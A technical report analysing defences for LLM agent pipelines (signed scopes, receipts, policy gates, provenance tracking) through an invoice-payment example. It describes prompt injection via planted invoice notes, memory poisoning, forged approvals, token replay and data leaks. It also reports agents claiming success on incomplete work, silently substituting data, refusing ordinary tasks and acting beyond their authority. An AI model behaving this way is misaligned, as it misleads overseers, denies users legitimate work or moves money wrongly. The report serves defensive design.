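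Comparing each link only with the previous one can lose a limit. Michalak's pseudocode for checking a chain compares budgets only if both links declare one. If the first agent leaves out the budget, the check passes and there is no limit to compare the next link against, so the next agent can declare any budget. Michalak's written rule that no link may be broader than the one before appears to forbid this, but a programmer who copied the pseudocode would not enforce that rule. In a macaroon, the earlier limit would remain in the token.

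Tallam argues that the intersection prevents the confused deputy problem, because a component cannot use more authority than its caller. This would have helped with Hardy's compiler, but it does not stop the planted note. The note arrives as data, so supplier 17 is not in the invoice agent's delegation chain, and the intersection still contains the company's permission to pay. To prevent this, the orchestrator would have to add the supplier to the chain whenever the agent reads the supplier's text, and leave the payment to a stage that had not read the invoice.

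Tallam supports the architecture's claims with structural arguments, not formal proofs. A reference implementation of the policy engine attenuated capabilities correctly in every trial, but Tallam leaves testing the full system with live agents to future work.

### Signing individual tool requests

An orchestrator can issue one scope for a whole session or sign each request separately. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. The model describes a tool call, and code turns the description into a manifest that lists the tool, the requested access, the policy and a timestamp. If the manifest complies with the policy, a component that the model cannot reach signs it. Another component verifies the signature before the tool runs and adds the manifest to an append-only transparency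 log.

The log stores digests in a Merkle tree. It combines the entries' digests in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single digest, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. In a log of 50,000 manifests, an auditor needs about 16 other digests to confirm that one manifest is present. The company has to keep copies of the root elsewhere, or whoever runs the log could rewrite it and compute a new root. The log makes the authorisation for a bad payment hard to hide afterwards, but it does not stop the payment.

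Jamshidi and colleagues switched off parts of the system to measure what each contributed:

| Configuration | Invalid manifests accepted | Replays detected |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.8% | 99.1% |
| Without signing | 18.7% | 61.3% |
| Without freshness check | 11.4% | 22.8% |
| Without canonical encoding | 6.7% | 95.2% |
| Without transparency log | 1.9% | 98.5% |

The pattern is plausible, but the exact figures deserve little weight. The workloads were mostly synthetic, and the published table of settings still contains placeholders where the signature algorithm and the number of runs should be. A correct signature check accepts practically no forgeries, so the 0.8% presumably comes from other kinds of invalid manifest. The model's prompt also contained instructions both to supply the timestamp and not to alter timestamps. In a payment pipeline, the signing component should set the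 timestamp itself.

### Skill manifests and human approval

Companies can extend agents with skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs. An outside developer might supply a skill for matching invoices, along with a signed manifest listing the capabilities the skill needs. Metere (2026) points out in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* that the signature shows only that someone endorsed the skill, not that its behavior matches the manifest.

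Without further evidence, a person would have to approve every irreversible action the agent takes while using the skill. Metere expects people to start approving such requests without reading them. In his design the manifest therefore includes a verification level, which determines when the system asks:

- Unverified: every irreversible action needs a decision.
- Declared: a trusted signer has examined the skill, and the system automatically approves irreversible actions that the manifest lists.
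- Tested: the skill has also passed a test with agents prompted to act destructively, and the system keeps comparing its log with the changes that actually occurred.
- Formal: a machine-checked proof shows that the skill stays within its declared capabilities. Metere describes this level as an aspiration.

Before a session starts, the system checks each skill's signature, the signer's authority to grant the claimed verification level, and whether the operator may load the skill. It then freezes the set of skills. The agent cannot raise a verification level, and the system treats an attempt to edit a skill as an irreversible action that needs a decision. An approved edit creates a new skill, which needs verification before the next session.

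Metere is inconsistent about capabilities missing from the manifest, denying them outright in one passage and letting a person approve them in another. Denial is safer for a payment pipeline, because the manifest would not set a firm limit if a person could approve exceptions.

The invoice pipeline would also need a more detailed list of capabilities than Metere's basic one, in which the payment capability specifies the kind of money and the amount but not the payee. Metere acknowledges that the comparison in the tested level checks the operation and its target but not the value transferred. A payment of €48,000 to supplier 17 would therefore match an approved payment of €4,800. In 27,000 simulated runs, the comparison caught every fault that Metere introduced and raised no false alarms, but the faults were of the four kinds it was designed to catch.

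Even a well-tested skill should remain subject to the finance department's gate. If a manifest lists payments, the declared verification level would let the agent pay without approval, even though company policy requires the manager's approval for payments of €500 or more. The verification level can reduce how many approvals are needed to address doubts about the skill, but the company may want an approval for other reasons.

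### The status of AgentROA

AgentROA covers whole sessions and chains of agents. Its gateway runs outside the agent's process and checks the envelope and each delegation before forwarding a call. The gateway signs a receipt for every call it permits or denies. Michalak published the design as an internet draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

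The draft is not a standard. Michalak submitted it as an individual, the IETF lists no publication stream for it, and it expired in October 2026. Internet drafts lapse after six months unless someone updates them, so the expiry is not a judgement on the design. Michalak's company, Nivalto, has filed a patent statement about the draft with the IETF (2026), which anyone planning to implement the draft would want to read.

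Other designs are no more settled. *AgentEnvelope Authority and Legitimacy* (2026), another internet draft, proposes deriving authority from a canonical description of the action instead of issuing a token. Madden says macaroons have no formal standard either.

### Valid signatures on bad scopes

Suppose an employee wants to clear a backlog of invoices and changes the scope's supplier field to "any". The orchestrator signs the scope, and the executor finds the signature valid. If an invoice contains an instruction to pay supplier 23, an accomplice already in the register, the scope will not prevent the agent from paying.

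The signing component can refuse such scopes by comparing them with a template for the stage. For payments, the template could forbid wildcards and require the ceiling to equal the amount in the match receipt. The orchestrator should also fill in the supplier from its own records. If it copies the supplier from the agent's request, it could sign a scope that authorises payment to a supplier the attacker chose.

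The policy gate still checks the payment and may catch a mistake in the scope. But if the same employee can loosen both the gate's policy and the template, one mistake by that employee can defeat both checks.

### Stolen and reused tokens

Macaroons are bearer tokens, so anyone who obtains one can present it. An agent could leak its token by following a planted instruction to email it. The example scope would limit a thief to one payment of up to €5,000 to supplier 17's registered account, though that could still be harmful if the thief is supplier 17.

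Birgisson and colleagues suggest making a token harder to use elsewhere by adding caveats that require a particular network address or a key associated with the client's connection. These don't help if the attacker controls the agent, because the agent's requests still come from the right address and connection. The orchestrator can avoid the leak by sending the scope directly to the executor and giving the agent only a task number.

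An attacker or a faulty retry loop could replay the same scope hundreds of times in the ten minutes before it expires. To prevent this, the `scope_id` acts as a nonce, a value that the orchestrator issues only once, and the executor marks it as used, as with a stage receipt. If the company runs several copies of the executor, they must share the record of used identifiers. They can delete an identifier once its scope has expired, because the expiry check will then reject the scope.

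The executor has to record a macaroon's original identifier, not its final signature. Otherwise the holder could add a harmless caveat, such as "amount ≤ €4,999", to change the signature and then use the token for a second payment.

Jamshidi and colleagues bound the risk of replay by dividing the timing error by the length of the validity window, so the bound shrinks as the window grows. The formula can't apply to copies presented within the window, because a longer window gives an attacker more time to use them.

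### Revocation before expiry

At 10:03 the finance department discovers that supplier 17's invoice is fraudulent. The scope is valid until 10:10, and nothing in its signature will change before then. Birgisson and colleagues list four general ways to withdraw authority early:

- issue credentials that last only a very short time;
- require recent evidence that the credential is still valid;
- consult an outside record, such as a list of revoked credentials;
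- split the authority, so that the holder must collect a fresh part before using it.

A scope that lasts 30 seconds would narrow the gap, but it would often expire before a slow agent finished its work. The orchestrator should at least issue the scope only after the finance manager approves the payment. Checking a revocation list works faster, but if the list is unavailable, the executor must either stop paying or risk using a revoked scope. For supplier invoices, a delayed payment usually costs less than one made with a revoked scope.

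AgentROA offers a blunt way to revoke envelopes. Each envelope contains a digest of the policy in force when it was issued, and the gateway rejects the envelope if the policy has changed. The finance department could therefore cancel every outstanding envelope by publishing a new policy version, but this would also interrupt legitimate payments.

Delegation makes revocation harder. Tallam's chain records what each participant could do when it delegated authority, so if at 10:03 the company withdraws the invoice agent's right to pay, the helper's chain still contains that right. Tallam limits the damage with short lifetimes and lets the gate narrow an agent's authority during a run, but someone has to trigger that change for the helper too.

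Revocation can also take effect late. In the largest run by Jamshidi and colleagues, with 50,000 manifests, revocation problems with one signing key caused more than 7,400 errors. Delays between cancelling a key and updating the verifiers contributed substantially. Metere wants the system to remove a skill at its next action if the signer has lost authority, but considers revocation during a session an open problem.

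### A tool that changes under the same name

The scope permits the action "pay", and the executor carries it out with a payment tool from an outside vendor. Suppose an update lets the tool accept an account number that overrides the supplier register. The tool's name has not changed, so the old scope now permits something the company never approved.

The orchestrator can add a digest of the approved tool version to the scope, and the executor can compare it with the installed version before paying. Metere uses the same idea for skills, where a test result applies only to the exact content that passed, so any edit invalidates the result. A version number in the manifest also lets the system reject an older signed version after it has encountered a newer one, which prevents an attacker from restoring a version with a known flaw.

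Wildcard permissions make the problem worse. In AgentROA, an envelope can permit every tool on a server, and the gateway uses the server's own list to determine which tools those are. If the company signs such a permission at 10:00 and the vendor adds a tool for changing account details at 10:05, the permission covers the new tool too. Listing each permitted tool by name avoids this.

Digests are less useful for a tool that runs on the vendor's server. The company can compute a digest of the tool's published description, but the vendor can change the code without changing the description. The executor can compare the bank's confirmation with the scope, but only after the money has moved. Even for local code, a digest does not cover data that the tool fetches while running. If the matching skill downloads exchange rates from a website, its digest stays the same when someone tampers with the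 rates.

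## How the mechanisms combine and where the joins fail

The €4,800 payment to supplier 17 has to get past a receipt check, the policy gate and a signed scope before any money moves. If nothing goes wrong, it takes these steps:

| Step | Who checks | What they check | Record they use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Code in the matching stage | PO-3312 and the invoice have the same supplier and total | Purchasing database |
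| Start approval | Orchestrator | An unused match receipt exists for this invoice and amount | The orchestrator's stage receipts |
| Judge the payment | Policy gate | The account is the registered one, and the amount is high enough to need a manager | Finance department's policy and supplier register |
| Approve | Finance manager | The company owes this payment | The gate's stored copy of the request |
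| Sign the scope | Orchestrator | Supplier, amount and task agree with the approved request | Match receipt and approval |
| Pay | Executor | The signature is valid, the request is within the scope, and the scope is unused | Orchestrator's public key and list of used scopes |

The agent suggests which purchase order to try and drafts the payment, but it cannot write to any record in the last column, so the planted note cannot redirect the money.

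Each step also relies on earlier ones. The executor has no access to the purchasing database, so it depends on the orchestrator to sign a scope only after a successful match. The orchestrator depends on the gate to read the current supplier register. A component can work correctly and still cause a bad payment if it receives wrong information.

### An adapter that signs the wrong account

So far, the executor has looked up the supplier's account itself. If the company switches to an executor that accepts only account numbers, it needs an adapter (a program that converts data from one format to another) between the orchestrator and the executor. The adapter receives "supplier 17", looks up the account and signs the finished payment order.

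If a bug or tampering causes the adapter to put an attacker's account in the order, every local check still passes. The match receipt is genuine, the gate compared the right account with the register, and the manager approved the right payment. The scope allows one payment of €4,800 to supplier 17, and the order still has that supplier's number and a valid signature from the adapter. The executor has no copy of the register, so it sends the money to the attacker.

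Zheng and Yang use almost the same example in *CONTINUITY*. A gate approves a transfer to a merchant's alias, then an adapter replaces the alias with an attacker's bank account and signs the result. A list of permitted tools doesn't help, because the operation is still a transfer. A permit for the exact final action doesn't help if the system issues it after the adapter runs, because it then covers the attacker's account. The signature proves which component produced the order, but not that the account belongs to the merchant the gate approved.

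A security-context discontinuity occurs when a fact that justifies an action is lost between one component and the next. This can happen in four ways.

- Truncation: a component drops the fact. If the adapter's output leaves out where the account came from, the executor cannot tell an account in the register from one in the invoice.
- Amplification: authority grows along the way. Approval to pay one invoice might become permission to pay all of supplier 17's invoices.
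- Rebinding: an approval ends up attached to something else. This is what the faulty adapter does, because the manager's approval of a payment to supplier 17 now covers a payment to the attacker.
- Staleness or replay: the fact is out of date, or a component uses a spent approval again.

Zheng and Yang also prove that a later check cannot make up for truncation on its own. Take two payment orders, $E$ and $E'$, that differ only in whether the account came from the register or from the invoice. If a component $q$ removes that detail, then

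$$q(E) = q(E')$$

A check that receives only the output of $q$ must treat both orders the same, even though it should permit one and refuse the other. The safe options are to refuse both or to fetch the missing detail from an authenticated record.

### A contract for each component

To prevent these failures, Zheng and Yang give every component a contract

$$C_i = (A_i, G_i, P_i, M_i)$$

For the company's adapter, the four parts could be:

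- Assumptions ($A_i$): the gate has authorised this payment under the current policy.
- Guarantees ($G_i$): the output contains a properly formed account number.
- Preserved fields ($P_i$): the amount, the invoice number and the identity of the agent stay the same.
- Permitted transformations ($M_i$): the destination may change from a supplier's name to an account number, but only if the supplier register links the two.

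A contract's assumptions must follow from the guarantees of earlier contracts. A guarantee counts only if its component's step passes verification, so a failure at the gate also invalidates the adapter's step.

Each component signs a record that contains digests of its input and output and a list of the fields it changed. The verifier recomputes the changes and rejects the step if the list is wrong. It also checks that the signing key belongs to the component the company assigned to that stage, so it rejects a gate decision or a new chain signed with the adapter's key.

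Any permitted change needs a witness, which is signed evidence from a trusted source that the new value follows from the old one. Here the supplier register would issue it. Let $v$ be the supplier name that enters the adapter, $v'$ the account number that comes out, and $w$ the witness. The verifier requires

$$v = w.\text{supplier} \quad \text{and} \quad v' = w.\text{account}$$

The witness also names the task, the field, the component and its contract, and it has an expiry time. In the example, the register's witness links supplier 17 to its real account, so the attacker's account fails the second condition. The adapter cannot forge a different witness because it does not have the register's key. But the verifier cannot independently check who owns an account, so if the register itself contains the attacker's account, the witness will be valid and the payment will go through.

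The amount also needs evidence, because it comes from the invoice. Zheng and Yang require a typed release, which is a signed permission for one value from one untrusted source to fill one field, provided the value is within a set range. A release for €4,800 cannot support a payment of €4,900, even if both amounts are within the range.

Once the whole chain passes, the verifier issues a single-use permit for the exact payment. Just before paying, the executor checks again that the permit is unused and unexpired, and that the policy and the original grant of authority still hold. This depends on complete mediation, since a second route to the bank would bypass the chain.

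### How CONTINUITY performed on its own fault list

Zheng and Yang tested a prototype of CONTINUITY against 32 classes of fault, such as a missing witness, a substituted destination and a reused permit. They built each fault into tasks from four domains: email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents. They ran 20 variations of each combination, for a total of 2,560 attack instances, and CONTINUITY prevented harmful effects in all of them. The same attacks succeeded far more often against six simpler configurations.

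| Configuration | What it checks | Attack instances with a harmful effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | Nothing | 100% |
| Tool allowlist | The name of the tool | 100% |
| Gateway policy | The policy, at the gate | 96.9% |
| Provenance gateway | The policy and the source of each field, at the gate | 84.4% |
| Effect-bound permit | The exact final action, but not how it arose | 81.3% |
| Gateway and finality | The policy at the gate and the exact final action, but not the adapter's work in between | 65.6% |
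| CONTINUITY | The whole chain | 0% |

This is a conformance test against a fault list that Zheng and Yang wrote themselves, and it does not estimate risk in use. Zheng and Yang, who co-founded the security company ZAST.AI, also designed the weaker configurations, none of which reproduces a named competitor. The test used no language model and inserted each harmful action directly. This fairly represents a compromised agent but does not measure how often one would attempt such an action.

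The percentages depend heavily on the list of faults. The 20 variations change names, amounts and identifiers but keep the same fault, so they are not independent attacks. The 65.6% is 84 of the 128 combinations of fault and domain. If the list had included more faults that this configuration catches, the figure would have been lower, but the configuration would have been no safer. A list also omits any fault its writers did not think of. After their first version, Zheng and Yang had to add a check on where a chain starts, because a component could otherwise sign its own starting record and then every later step.

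The ablations, in which one check was switched off at a time, are more informative about the design. They used one instance of each of the 128 combinations. Removing the contract checks let harmful effects through in 24 combinations, even though the components still signed their records and the digests still linked each step to the next. Signed logs alone would therefore not have stopped these faults. Removing the record of where each field came from also let harmful effects through in 24 combinations, as did leaving a route around the executor. The number was 16 without authentication of the chain's starting point, 12 without the check on releases, and eight without the check on witnesses.

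Switching off the rule against widening authority let none of the tested faults through, because other checks caught them. Zheng and Yang warn that this does not make the rule unnecessary, since a different fault might get past those checks.

The prototype completed all 700 benign tasks without human help, including 300 that used an outside value with a valid release. Every benign task also included a legitimate change from an alias to an address, so the prototype wasn't secure merely because it blocked all changes. It referred another 200 ambiguous tasks, in which an outside value had no release, for an outside decision. However, the benign tasks came with the required evidence, so they don't show how often a real company would have to stop a legitimate payment because it lacked a witness or a release.

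Verification took a median of 4.21 milliseconds, and the full process from building the chain to executing the action took 7.17 milliseconds. These times exclude the network, the model and permanent storage. Delays this short would hardly matter for an invoice that waits hours for a manager. Writing and maintaining a contract for each component would probably cost the company much more than these delays.

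### Approving one exact effect, once

The company could also look up the account before asking for approval, so that the manager approves the actual account number. If the adapter later changed the number, the company could see that it differed from the approved one. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system, CXI, that works roughly this way. Its action manifest includes everything that determines an action's effect, such as the exact arguments, the identity behind the request, the policy version, the adapter version and the state of the system that the action will change.

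CXI permits an action only if three kinds of authority refer to the same manifest. For the invoice payment, they would be:

- Field authority: the account comes from the supplier register.
- Effect authority: someone with the power to do so has approved a transfer of €4,800 to that account.
- Invocation authority: this payment may take place now.

Effect authority matters most when the same text can have different results. If the manager approves "pay the outstanding balance" on Monday, the same instruction could pay a different sum on Tuesday. In Santos-Grueiro's example, approval of a patch (a file of changes to a program) covers the contents of the program's files before and after the change, so nobody can use that approval to apply the same patch to a different version.

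Text in an invoice might lead the agent to pay twice while leaving every field correct, and field checks cannot catch this. CXI therefore controls invocation authority by requiring a capability for the call itself. A ledger marks the capability as spent in one indivisible step and issues a lease. The executor will not act without the lease, which is valid only for that manifest, so changing the account afterwards invalidates it.

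Santos-Grueiro compared CXI with three partial designs on 20 constructed attacks. A design that tracked the source of each argument stopped 12. One with capabilities for individual fields but no ledger stopped 10, and one with a ledger but no field check stopped 8. CXI stopped all 20 and allowed all six legitimate actions. The system's designer again chose the attacks, so the useful result is the pattern of gaps, not the rates.

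Tests with live agents provide somewhat better evidence. In 400 tasks on software repositories, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised field, effect or call getting through. The agents completed 231 tasks safely. In 73 others, the system could not parse the agent's output, and in 61 the output was parsed but the effect lacked authorisation. In the remaining 35, the agent took an authorised action that did not accomplish the task. Exact approval does not prevent this, because it only ensures that the approved action is the one that runs.

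In a smaller test of the ledger, covering ten fault cases and 29 attempts to spend a capability, no action went through twice. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that every effect will happen exactly once, because that also depends on the receiving system rejecting duplicates.

For a pipeline with one adapter, approving the account number is probably the simpler repair, but any later change, however legitimate, requires a new approval. CONTINUITY can accept a change after approval if the change has a witness, but the company then has to maintain more keys and rules. Both approaches still require someone to decide what each field may do. Santos-Grueiro had to classify 149 fields for 24 tool endpoints, and the first audit found 18 problems, including approvals in natural language and values with no limit on where they could be used.

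### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows similarly separates proposing from executing. It runs coding agents for tasks such as sorting bug reports, writing tests and updating documentation. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, dates the general release to 28 October 2026. A developer describes the task in plain English, and a compiler turns the description into a series of jobs for GitHub's automation service.

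The order of the jobs serves much the same purpose as stage receipts. In GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the agent's job has only read permissions. To open an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or request, the agent calls a gateway that adds the request to a file. A separate detection job then examines the output, and the jobs with write access start only if it reports no threat. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, requires the file to pass through GitHub's artifact storage and rules out network connections, environment variables and shared folders. Like the agent's draft payment, the file contains a request and doesn't prove that the agent did its work properly.

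Ordinary code in the write jobs acts as a policy gate. It limits the number of operations, checks their targets and removes dangerous content from the text. The workflow's author sets these limits, and the system detects tampering by comparing a hash of the configuration with the hash from compilation. The code takes the issue number from the event that started the workflow, so the agent cannot choose which issue to change unless the author sets the target to a wildcard.

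GitHub's access tokens are the closest equivalent to signed capability scopes. The agent's token allows reading, while a job that creates issues gets a token that allows writing to issues but not to pull requests. These scopes are broader than the one for the €4,800 payment, because a token for writing to issues isn't limited to one issue or comment. The code in the write job has to enforce that narrower limit, and if it picks the wrong issue, the token won't prevent the change.

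In GitHub's system, an agent can use a temporary identifier for an issue that does not exist yet. The write job later replaces it with the real number, much as the adapter replaces a supplier's name with an account. GitHub requires the write job to stop if the final target differs from the authorised one, unless the author allowed a wildcard. The write job also cleans the text after the detection job has approved it, so the published text may differ from the approved text. Trusted code does the cleaning, but the detection job would not catch any errors that code introduced.

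The policy gate is the weakest of the three mechanisms here. Its fixed rules can count issues and check where they go, but they cannot determine whether a plausible comment contains something it should not. By default, the detection job leaves that judgement to a language model running on the same AI engine as the agent, so planted text may defeat both. Workflow authors can add conventional security scanners. GitHub acknowledges that an agent may still produce inappropriate content that looks legitimate and stays within the limits.

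Read access adds to the risk, because an agent that cannot write to a repository may still reveal what it has read there. In *GitLost*, a report from the vendor Noma Security, Levi found that outsiders could obtain private repository data through the system while it was in preview. For public repositories, GitHub now by default gives the agent only content from owners, members and collaborators. This makes prompt injection harder, but a trusted collaborator can still paste in text from elsewhere.

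The separation also depends on how each author configures the workflow. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the protections do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. An author who adds either can create a route to the repository that bypasses the gate. In strict mode, GitHub's compiler rejects write permissions for the agent, but someone still has to check what a custom job can do.

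## What tests with a compromised agent show, and what harm remains

If an attacker controls the agent that approves payments, the agent will approve the €4,800 transfer to the account in the planted note. If the executor relies on that approval alone, the attacker gets the money. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline to test this situation and measured separately whether the review failed and whether the harmful action took place.

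### A reviewer that approves everything

The pipeline has four roles:

- The Supervisor is ordinary code that calls the others in a fixed order.
- The Researcher retrieves documents and summarises them.
- The Validator reads the summary and approves or rejects the task.
- The Executor carries out approved actions on a database of 1,000 email records.

The Executor's tools made actual changes to the database, so the researchers could tell whether an action had taken effect. They wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, covering 13 types of action. The Researcher and the Validator used the same Gemma 4 model. They ran each condition with three random seeds, for 180 trials per condition.

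With the defence on, the Executor makes two checks before it acts. It verifies a signed, single-use token for one task, and it queries a separate policy program to check whether the proposed action is allowed on the resources involved. The policy program never reads the retrieved documents.

In what Safin and colleagues call memory poisoning, a script replaces the Validator and writes a forged approval into the agents' shared memory. The script also has the signing key, so it can produce a valid token. In the other attack, agent hijacking, the Researcher retrieves a document containing a false claim that someone has already approved the task. The Validator still works normally, but it reads a summary that includes the claim and has no information about its source.

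Two rates describe the outcome:

$$\text{Unsafe action rate} = \frac{\text{unsafe tasks that reach execution}}{\text{all unsafe tasks}}$$

$$\text{Judgment bypass rate} = \frac{\text{attacked unsafe tasks that escape genuine review}}{\text{all attacked unsafe tasks}}$$

In the hijacking attack, an unsafe task counts as escaping review if the Validator approves it.

| Attack | Defence | Unsafe action rate | Judgment bypass rate | Safe tasks blocked |
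|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | On | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Agent hijacking | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Agent hijacking | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

Under memory poisoning, the defence stopped every unsafe action even though the reviewer remained compromised in every trial. The reviewer was a script that never calls the model, so the 100% bypass rate was built into the test and doesn't measure how easily an attacker could take over a real reviewer. The script is a reasonable stand-in for a reviewer that an attacker already controls, much like the harmful actions that Zheng and Yang inserted directly in their CONTINUITY tests.

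### Which check stopped the attack

Safin and colleagues then tried each check on its own against memory poisoning. With only the token check, every unsafe action went through. With only the policy check, none did. The attacker had the signing key and could easily make a valid token, but the key gave no control over the policy.

The invoice pipeline would likewise depend on the policy gate alone if the approving agent's process held the key for signing payment scopes.

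This comparison used one seed and tested only an attacker who had the key, so it doesn't show that tokens are useless. An attacker without the key should be unable to forge a token or reuse an old one, but Safin and colleagues did not test this.

The policy was also unusually accurate. In the main experiment it was a copy of the labels that marked each task as safe or unsafe, so the unsafe action rate of 0% shows only that the Executor enforced the answers it received. The researchers repeated the test with a handwritten list of permitted actions that did not use the labels, and the rate was still 0%. But the same group wrote the list and the tasks, and the list matched the labels in all 60 cases. A finance department's policy for real invoices would probably be wrong in some cases.

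### A forged approval that blocked honest work

The hijacking attack caused no unsafe actions even with the defence off, because the Validator rejected all the unsafe tasks itself. This part of the experiment therefore doesn't show how well the token and policy checks work.

The test does show that a planted document can disrupt honest work. The Validator treated the forged approval as a warning sign and rejected about half of the safe tasks too. The drop from 59.3% to 49.1% with the defence on must be chance variation, since the two checks can only stop actions that the Validator has already approved.

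To reduce these false blocks, Safin and colleagues added an agent called the Observer between the Researcher and the Validator. The Observer used the same model and removed claims that someone had already reviewed or approved the task. It could not approve or block anything. The share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4%.

The judgment bypass rate rose from 0% to 4.2% (three of 72 unsafe trials), but the Executor still stopped all three actions. Safin and colleagues think that without the conspicuous claim, the Validator assessed the tasks on their merits and occasionally made a mistake. The Observer removed the claim in 97.2% of attacked trials, but the claim was so explicit that this result is little evidence of how well the Observer would catch subtler wording. A company could use such a filter to get more invoices processed, but shouldn't rely on it to prevent fraud.

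### Harm within the agent's scope

An action can comply with every rule and still be harmful. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) measured how often this happens in a system that checks an agent's scope, forbidden combinations of actions and the task's declared purpose. To simulate a compromised model, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one.

In 609 pairings of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, the system stopped every attempt to send data out. Attacks that altered or created records succeeded in 12.1% of cases, down from 90.5%. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded, 14 used the same type of action that the task required, such as creating a calendar event. Each of the other four used a combination of actions that the policy had failed to forbid.

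The gap was much larger on InjecAgent, a benchmark that includes 510 attacks meant to do direct harm. Of these, 60.4% got through because each needed only a single action that was within scope. Muruaga's system does not check the details of individual calls. A gate that did would probably catch some of these attacks. Even without that check, the system lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate on legitimate AgentDojo tasks by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve held actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

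Checking the details of each request lets fewer attacks succeed, but does not stop them all. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes an executor that runs only the exact request the policy has approved. Ma and Schmid acted as a fully compromised agent and tried 25 times to get around it, for example by altering or reusing approvals. The executor refused all 25 attempts and accepted four legitimate requests. In a separate test on AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, four of 629 attacks succeeded, all with actions that the policy allowed. Three involved the wrong recipient or missing context, and one changed the wrong object.

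The invoice pipeline could have this problem with the timing of a payment. Suppose supplier 17's invoice for €4,800 isn't due for 60 days, but a planted note leads the agent to propose payment today. The match is genuine, the account is in the register, and the finance manager confirms that the company owes the money. Two other invoices of €4,000 each are due today. After paying supplier 17, the company can pay only one of them within its daily limit of €10,000, so the other is late and incurs a fee.

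The company could fix this by taking payment terms from its own contracts and having ordinary code choose the order of payments, but someone would first have to think of the rule.

According to its *Incident Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute found in summer 2026 that agents under test had taken unsanctioned actions where their access exceeded their intended authority.

### False facts in genuine results

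Suppose the €4,800 invoice is for 40 chairs at €120 each, but only 30 chairs arrived. The matching agent takes the delivery figure from the supplier's delivery note, which lists 40. Code confirms that the invoice, the order and the delivery figure agree, and the orchestrator issues a match receipt. The receipt is genuine, but the company overpays by €1,200.

This can happen without a dishonest supplier. *Kaer* (2026), a system that lets groups of agents revise their plans safely, failed some ordinary tasks with no attack under way. In about a third of the failed trials that produced a wrong result, every agent had reported success. Some agents had submitted incomplete lists of failing software tests, for instance. Adding a language model to check the outputs raised the completion rate.

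*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that when an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for a similar machine or a nearby period without saying so. The agent that had asked for the data could then use it without noticing the substitution.

Code can catch some of these substitutions, for example by comparing the dates in the result with the dates requested. For the chairs, the matching stage should get the number delivered from a record the company's own warehouse staff made when they counted them. If the staff miscount, the receipt will still be wrong.

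### Leaks through permitted outputs

A bank transfer usually includes a short reference that the recipient can read. Suppose the agent writes this reference and follows an instruction in a planted note to include the price supplier 23 charges for the same chairs. The payment goes to the right account for the right amount, but supplier 17 learns a competitor's price from its bank statement.

Ma and Schmid found that most of the remaining leaks in their system occurred through a permitted output of this sort. Their system stores protected data outside the agent and gives the agent only a reference number and a short summary. Across 496 attack scenarios, it reduced the share with a leak from 94.0% to 3.2%. In 15 of the 16 scenarios that still had a leak, the protected data appeared in the agent's final answer.

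In another test, agents could read the protected data, but the executor still checked every action. The agents leaked data in messages to each other in 5 of 24 attacked scenarios, compared with none when they could not read it. The executor could not prevent these leaks because the agents had the data before they proposed any action.

The simplest fix for the payment reference is to have the orchestrator fill in the invoice number. The matching agent also doesn't need to see supplier 23's prices, so they can be withheld. Neither measure stops an agent from inferring protected information from what it is allowed to see, as agents did with the email addresses in the tests of Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement.

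### Agents that don't do the work

A gate that can refuse payments still can't make an agent propose one. For example, an honest Supplier 17 might use accounting software that prints "approved for payment" on every invoice. An approving agent as cautious as the Validator could reject them all, and the supplier might stop delivering.

Models can also refuse work when there is no planted text. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks that contained no attack. They suspect the model recognised features of a benchmark designed around prompt injection. If so, the rate may be much lower in normal use.

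The orchestrator can set a deadline for each stage and send the invoice to a person if no result arrives. This limits the delay, but an attacker who causes many refusals can create a lot of work for the staff.

An agent that skips its work is more dangerous if its job is to stop something. Suppose an agent checks invoices for fraud, and the company pays every invoice the agent doesn't report. An attacker then only has to stop the agent from reporting. The payment stage should require a receipt for a completed fraud check, so that the invoice isn't paid if the agent does nothing. The agent could still complete the check and miss the fraud.

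### Tracking where each value came from

Several of these problems arise because the agent mixes the company's instructions with data from outsiders. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the two apart and records where each value came from. It builds on Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern, which uses two language models with different roles.

As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design, a privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, but cannot instruct the privileged model. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools. For the invoice, the program could look like this:

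```
invoice = read_file("invoice-2291.pdf")
amount  = extract("total due in euros", invoice)   # quarantined model
account = lookup_register(supplier="17")
pay(account, amount)
```

The privileged model writes this program without seeing the invoice, so the planted note cannot add a step. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and who may read it. The labels list the invoice as a source for `amount` and the supplier register as a source for `account`. Before the payment runs, a policy checks the labels and can block the payment if the account did not come from the register.

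The labels would also help protect the competitor's price. If only the finance department may read supplier 23's prices, the policy can block them from a reference that supplier 17 will receive. For the chairs, the label would show that the number delivered came from the supplier's delivery note, and the policy could require the warehouse record instead. But the labels don't show whether a value is true. If the quarantined model misreads €4,800 as €8,400, the label will still correctly name the invoice as the source.

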